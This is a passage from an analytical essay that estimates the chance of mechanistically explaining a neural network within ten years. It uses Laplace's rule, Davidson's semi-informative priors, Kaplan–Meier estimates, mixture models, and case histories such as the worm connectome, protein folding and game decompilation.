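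This correction goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow after seeing it rise *N* times. His answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as if the observer had seen one more sunrise and one failure. Davidson shows why forecasters shouldn't simply apply this rule to research. If each year counts as one attempt, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, before any work begins. Counting each month as an attempt raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modified rule for events over time. The rate per year used here doesn't depend on how long each attempt is assumed to last.

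Davidson prefers to add between half a success and one success. He tests this by imagining someone who starts by giving researchers a 1 in 100 chance of success each year and then sees them fail. With a tenth of a success added, fifty failures would cut the chance to 1 in 600, which he thinks is too large a change. With ten successes added, a hundred failures would cut it only to 1 in 110, which seems too small a change.

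But the 4% figure includes no initial scepticism about the problem. If the forecaster began with Davidson's 1 in 300 a year, in a prior worth half a success, and then updated on the 117 years of failure, the ten-year chance would be about 2%.

### Why a single rate misleads

One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for the rate puts the ten-year chance anywhere from 0.2% to 37%. That interval is valid only if all four cases share a rate, and they almost certainly don't. At 1/119 a year, half of all cases would take more than 82 years and only 1.7% would finish within two, but one of the four took two years.

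Forecasters can avoid assuming a constant rate by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which statisticians developed for records with unfinished cases. Each time a case finishes, they multiply the share still open by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not finish. Here, one of the four cases finishes at two years, so the share still open falls from 100% to 75% and stays there for as long as the record runs. The estimated chance of an explanation within ten years is therefore 25%, three times the pooled figure from the same data. The estimate for fifty years is also 25%, because the method raises the estimate only at times when a case in the record finished.

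A mixture represents the uncertainty better. Suppose the forecaster gives a weight of 0.2 to the possibility that networks belong to a class like software, with a median time of two years, and 0.8 to a class like the biological cases, at half a success in 117 years. The weights are only for illustration. After two years, half of the software-like cases would still be open, after four years a quarter, and after ten years one in 32. The ten-year chance of success is

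$$0.2\times\left(1-\tfrac{1}{32}\right)+0.8\times 0.042\approx 0.19+0.03\approx 23\%$$

About 85% of that chance comes from the software-like class, so the forecast depends mainly on the weight given to that class. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the forecast to about 41%, while doubling the biological rate would raise it only to about 26%. The biological record affects the forecast mostly by limiting how large the weight can reasonably be.

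The mixture also behaves differently from a single rate as time passes. If nobody has explained a network after five years, that is a surprise for the software-like class, in which only about 18% of cases would still be open. In the biology-like class, 98% would be. The new weight on software is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.177}{0.2\times 0.177+0.8\times 0.979}\approx 4\%$$

and the chance of success in the following ten years drops from 23% to about 8%. With a single known rate of 1/119, the forecast would stay at 8% no matter how long the wait lasted.

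### The years that have already passed

Researchers have already been trying for longer than five years. If the weight of 0.2 describes what a forecaster believed in 2015, when modern interpretability began, eleven years without success have reduced it to about 0.6%, and the chance of success in the next ten years is just under 5%. If it describes what the forecaster believes now, it must already take those eleven years into account. To have 20% left today, the forecaster would have needed a weight of about 92% on the software-like class in 2015, and few people would have been that confident.

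One could still defend a weight of 20% by arguing that the early years barely count, because only a few people were working on the problem and most were studying parts of networks instead of trying to explain a whole one. Networks might also be like software but take longer, because no exact check exists. With a median of ten years instead of two, a weight of 20% in 2015 would have fallen only to about 11% by now, and the chance for the next ten years would be about 9%.

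By contrast, interpretability's own record barely changes the pooled result. Adding it as a fifth case with eleven years of unfinished work changes the rate from 1/119 to 1/130 and the ten-year chance from 8% to 7%. The most relevant case has the least influence because the pooled method gives a year of work on a neural network the same weight as a year of work on yeast or worms.

Another limitation of Davidson's model is that it treats every year as an independent attempt with the same unknown chance of success, although most research projects have to complete several steps. In a discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong explainer, a commenter objected that research has no clear "first trial" and called the idea useless. Someone else pointed out that Davidson drops this assumption in some versions of his model, and that his results depend more on the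 starting probability.

In the versions with several steps, the annual chance begins very low, rises for decades and then slowly declines. Davidson finds that after about fifty years these models agree with the simpler one to within a factor of two. AI research, which he dates from 1956, is past that point, but interpretability is only about eleven years old and still in the period when the models differ most. The models also converge only because they leave the number of remaining steps unspecified. Someone who thinks interpretability still needs both a better way to divide a network into parts and a reliable test of explanations should lower the estimate for the next few years.

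### Changing the dates and the milestone

The table changes one choice at a time in the pooled calculation for mechanistic explanation:

| Change | Record | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 success in 119 years | 8% |
| Count the worm from 2014, when the recording tools were arriving | 1 in 91 | 10% |
| Count the worm from 2019 and the genome from 2022, when researchers had filled the gaps | 1 in 67 | 14% |
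| Count software from 1996, when the game came out | 1 in 140 | 7% |
| Require an account of what all the game's code is for | 0 in 126, plus half a success | 4% |
| Count protein folding as explained by 2020 | 2 in 113 | 16% |

The example counts years from different starting points for biology and software. For the worm and the genome, it counts from the readout, whether or not many people were working on them. For *Super Mario 64*, it counts two years from when volunteers started the reconstruction, although anyone with the right equipment could have copied the cartridge 21 years earlier. Counting every case from the readout would make software look about as slow as the genome has been so far, while counting from the start of serious work would shorten the worm's time. Either rule is defensible, but a forecaster who uses one for biology and the other for software exaggerates the difference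 between them.

Davidson found that the starting date matters less to a forecaster who was pessimistic at the outset. With an initial chance of 1 in 300 a year, moving the start of AI research from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. With an initial chance of 1 in 50 a year, the same move raises it from 12% to 19%. Decades without AGI lower a pessimist's estimate less than an optimist's, because the pessimist already expected them.

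The last two rows of the table vary what counts as reaching the milestone. If explaining a game means knowing what all its code is for, the record loses its only success. If Ken Dill is right that physicists had largely explained protein folding before AlphaFold, protein structure counts as a success instead of a failure. These two changes produce a fourfold difference, even though the historical facts stay the same.

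The 16% for behavioural prediction is even less useful than the figure for explanation. It includes 40 years in which biologists studying the worm lacked the kinds of measurements that researchers already have for every neural network. Leaving out the worm raises the figure to 24%. Leaving out the genome as well would raise it to about 33%, but that figure would rest on only two cases, both successes.

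### Effort, size and help from AI

Calendar years are a poor measure of work. Four authors spent seven years, or at most 28 author-years, on the worm's signalling atlas. If 30 volunteers reconstructed *Ocarina of Time* in 21 months, they spent more than 50 volunteer-years on it, though few can have worked full time. The game may therefore have taken more work than the atlas, even though it took a quarter of the time. Nobody has published comparable counts of researcher-years for all four cases, so the pooled rate can't simply be converted from calendar years to researcher-years.

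Davidson treats each 1% increase in a field's total researcher-years as one attempt. This assumes that the hundredth researcher-year adds much more than the ten-thousandth. A field that grows at a steady percentage has the same number of attempts each year, and a faster-growing field has more. He takes 4.3% a year as typical growth, based on the number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014, and about 11% for AI, based on the growth in published papers. A decade of growth at 11% contains as many attempts as about 25 years at 4.3%. When he measured effort this way, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

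If interpretability grew as fast as AI research and the four past cases grew at the typical rate, the same adjustment would raise the pooled ten-year chance from 8% to 19%. Both assumptions are guesses. Interpretability has probably grown faster than AI research as a whole because it started much smaller, but a field can't keep growing at that pace for long.

Adjusting for size is more hazardous. The *Super Mario 64* cartridge held 8 megabytes, and a terabyte of weights is 125,000 times as much. Suppose the time needed grows as size to the power *a*, starting from two years for the game:

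| *a* | Years for a terabyte of weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 707 |
| 1 | 250,000 |

The case histories give no usable value for *a*, because the larger systems did not consistently take longer. A forecaster who uses software as the reference class for a large language model is therefore relying mostly on an assumption about size, which has the same defect as Kaufman's factor of a hundred between a worm and a human brain. The calculations above avoid this problem by ignoring size, but this probably makes reverse engineering look too fast for the software-like class.

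AI labour works in the other direction, and recent results in mathematics give an early indication of how much it could matter. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying degrees of independence, solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a research-level test.

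One solved conjecture isn't enough to overturn a base rate. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal estimated from conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia that half are resolved within 117 years. At that rate, 38% would be resolved within 80 years, so it isn't surprising that one from 1946 has now been solved. A sustained rise in the number solved each year would be much stronger evidence that the rate has changed. The Decoder says that AI had already helped with other problems, including several associated with Paul Erdős, which suggests that such a rise may have begun.

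For neural networks, a forecaster can represent AI labour as a multiplier on the hazard rate. A twofold speed-up, as when agents do half the work, raises the pooled ten-year chance from 8% to 15%. A ninefold speed-up, as when they do 90% of it, raises the chance to 53%. The same multipliers applied to the biological rate alone give 8% and 32%. These figures assume that the whole speed-up is available from the first day and that someone can judge the agents' explanations, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for an explanation of how a network works.

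This adjustment moves the forecast more than any other that has a plausible justification. The past cases also offer the least guidance on it, because people did nearly all the work in them. *Snowboard Kids 2* is an exception, but it involved software whose results could be checked exactly, which is the most favourable setting for AI agents.

### Famous cases and missing ones

The four cases are in this comparison because people remember them. Writers cite the worm because researchers have failed to simulate it for so long, and AlphaFold because it succeeded so suddenly. An attempt that took an ordinary amount of time on an ordinary problem would have attracted less attention, so the sample probably contains too many extreme durations, both short and long.

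Bergal lists similar biases for mathematical conjectures. People may remember an old conjecture more readily if it has been solved, especially recently, which makes problems look easier. They also remember unusually hard conjectures, which has the opposite effect. Bergal doesn't try to estimate which effect is larger.

For software the direction is clearer, because news sites report reconstructions when they are complete. If ten of 40 projects each finished after two years and the other 30 each stalled after three without anyone reporting it, someone who knew only about the ten would calculate a rate of 10 successes in 20 years of work, or 0.5 a year. Counting all 40 gives 10 successes in 110 years, or about 0.09 a year. The chance of finishing within ten years then falls from 99% to 60%, which would reduce the mixture's overall forecast from 23% to about 15%. The real number of stalled projects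 is unknown.

Four cases would be too few even without these biases. Dropping the genome from the pooled calculation raises the estimate for explanation to 10%, dropping the worm raises it to 12%, and dropping protein structure raises it to 14%. Dropping software instead halves it. The cases also aren't fully independent, since AlphaFold has already helped biologists look for the functions of unknown genes, and interpretability researchers are now studying a neural network trained on genomes.

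A larger class reduces the influence of any one case but is usually less relevant. Bergal's conjectures give a ten-year chance of about 6%, and the formula fits the data closely. But conjectures are precise questions with checkable answers, unlike the goal of fully understanding a network. Davidson's class of ambitious technologies is perhaps closer. He lists 11 successes, with a median of 75 years, and lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. His conservative estimate of 1 in 300, applied to interpretability from 2015, gives a ten-year chance of about 3%, and his optimistic estimate of 1 in 50 gives about 14%.

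These results fall in roughly the same range as the 4% to 16% from the four case histories. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who chooses problems that took between a few years and a century to solve will get a rate of roughly 1% a year, whatever the subject.

### A problem that may have no solution

All of these calculations except the Kaplan–Meier one imply that researchers will eventually succeed if they keep trying. That is a strong assumption, since some supporters of the goal think it might be impossible. The remedy is to estimate the share of projects that never finish separately from the time the rest take, as Fox did for curriculum teams.

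In the mixture, this means adding a class with a hazard rate of zero. Suppose a forecaster gives it a weight of 0.2, leaves 0.2 on software and reduces the biological class to 0.6. The ten-year chance of success falls only from 23% to 22%, because the biological class contributed little to it. Over longer periods the effect is larger, since the chance of success can never exceed 80%.

Waiting is a slow way to find out whether a problem is impossible or merely hard. After ten years, 96% of the biology-like cases would still be open, compared with all of the impossible ones. In Davidson's example, a forecaster who starts with a 20% weight on AGI being impossible, and otherwise expects a 1 in 300 chance of success each year, should raise that weight only to 23% after 64 years of failure. With an initial chance of 1 in 20 a year, the same 64 years should raise it to 52%.
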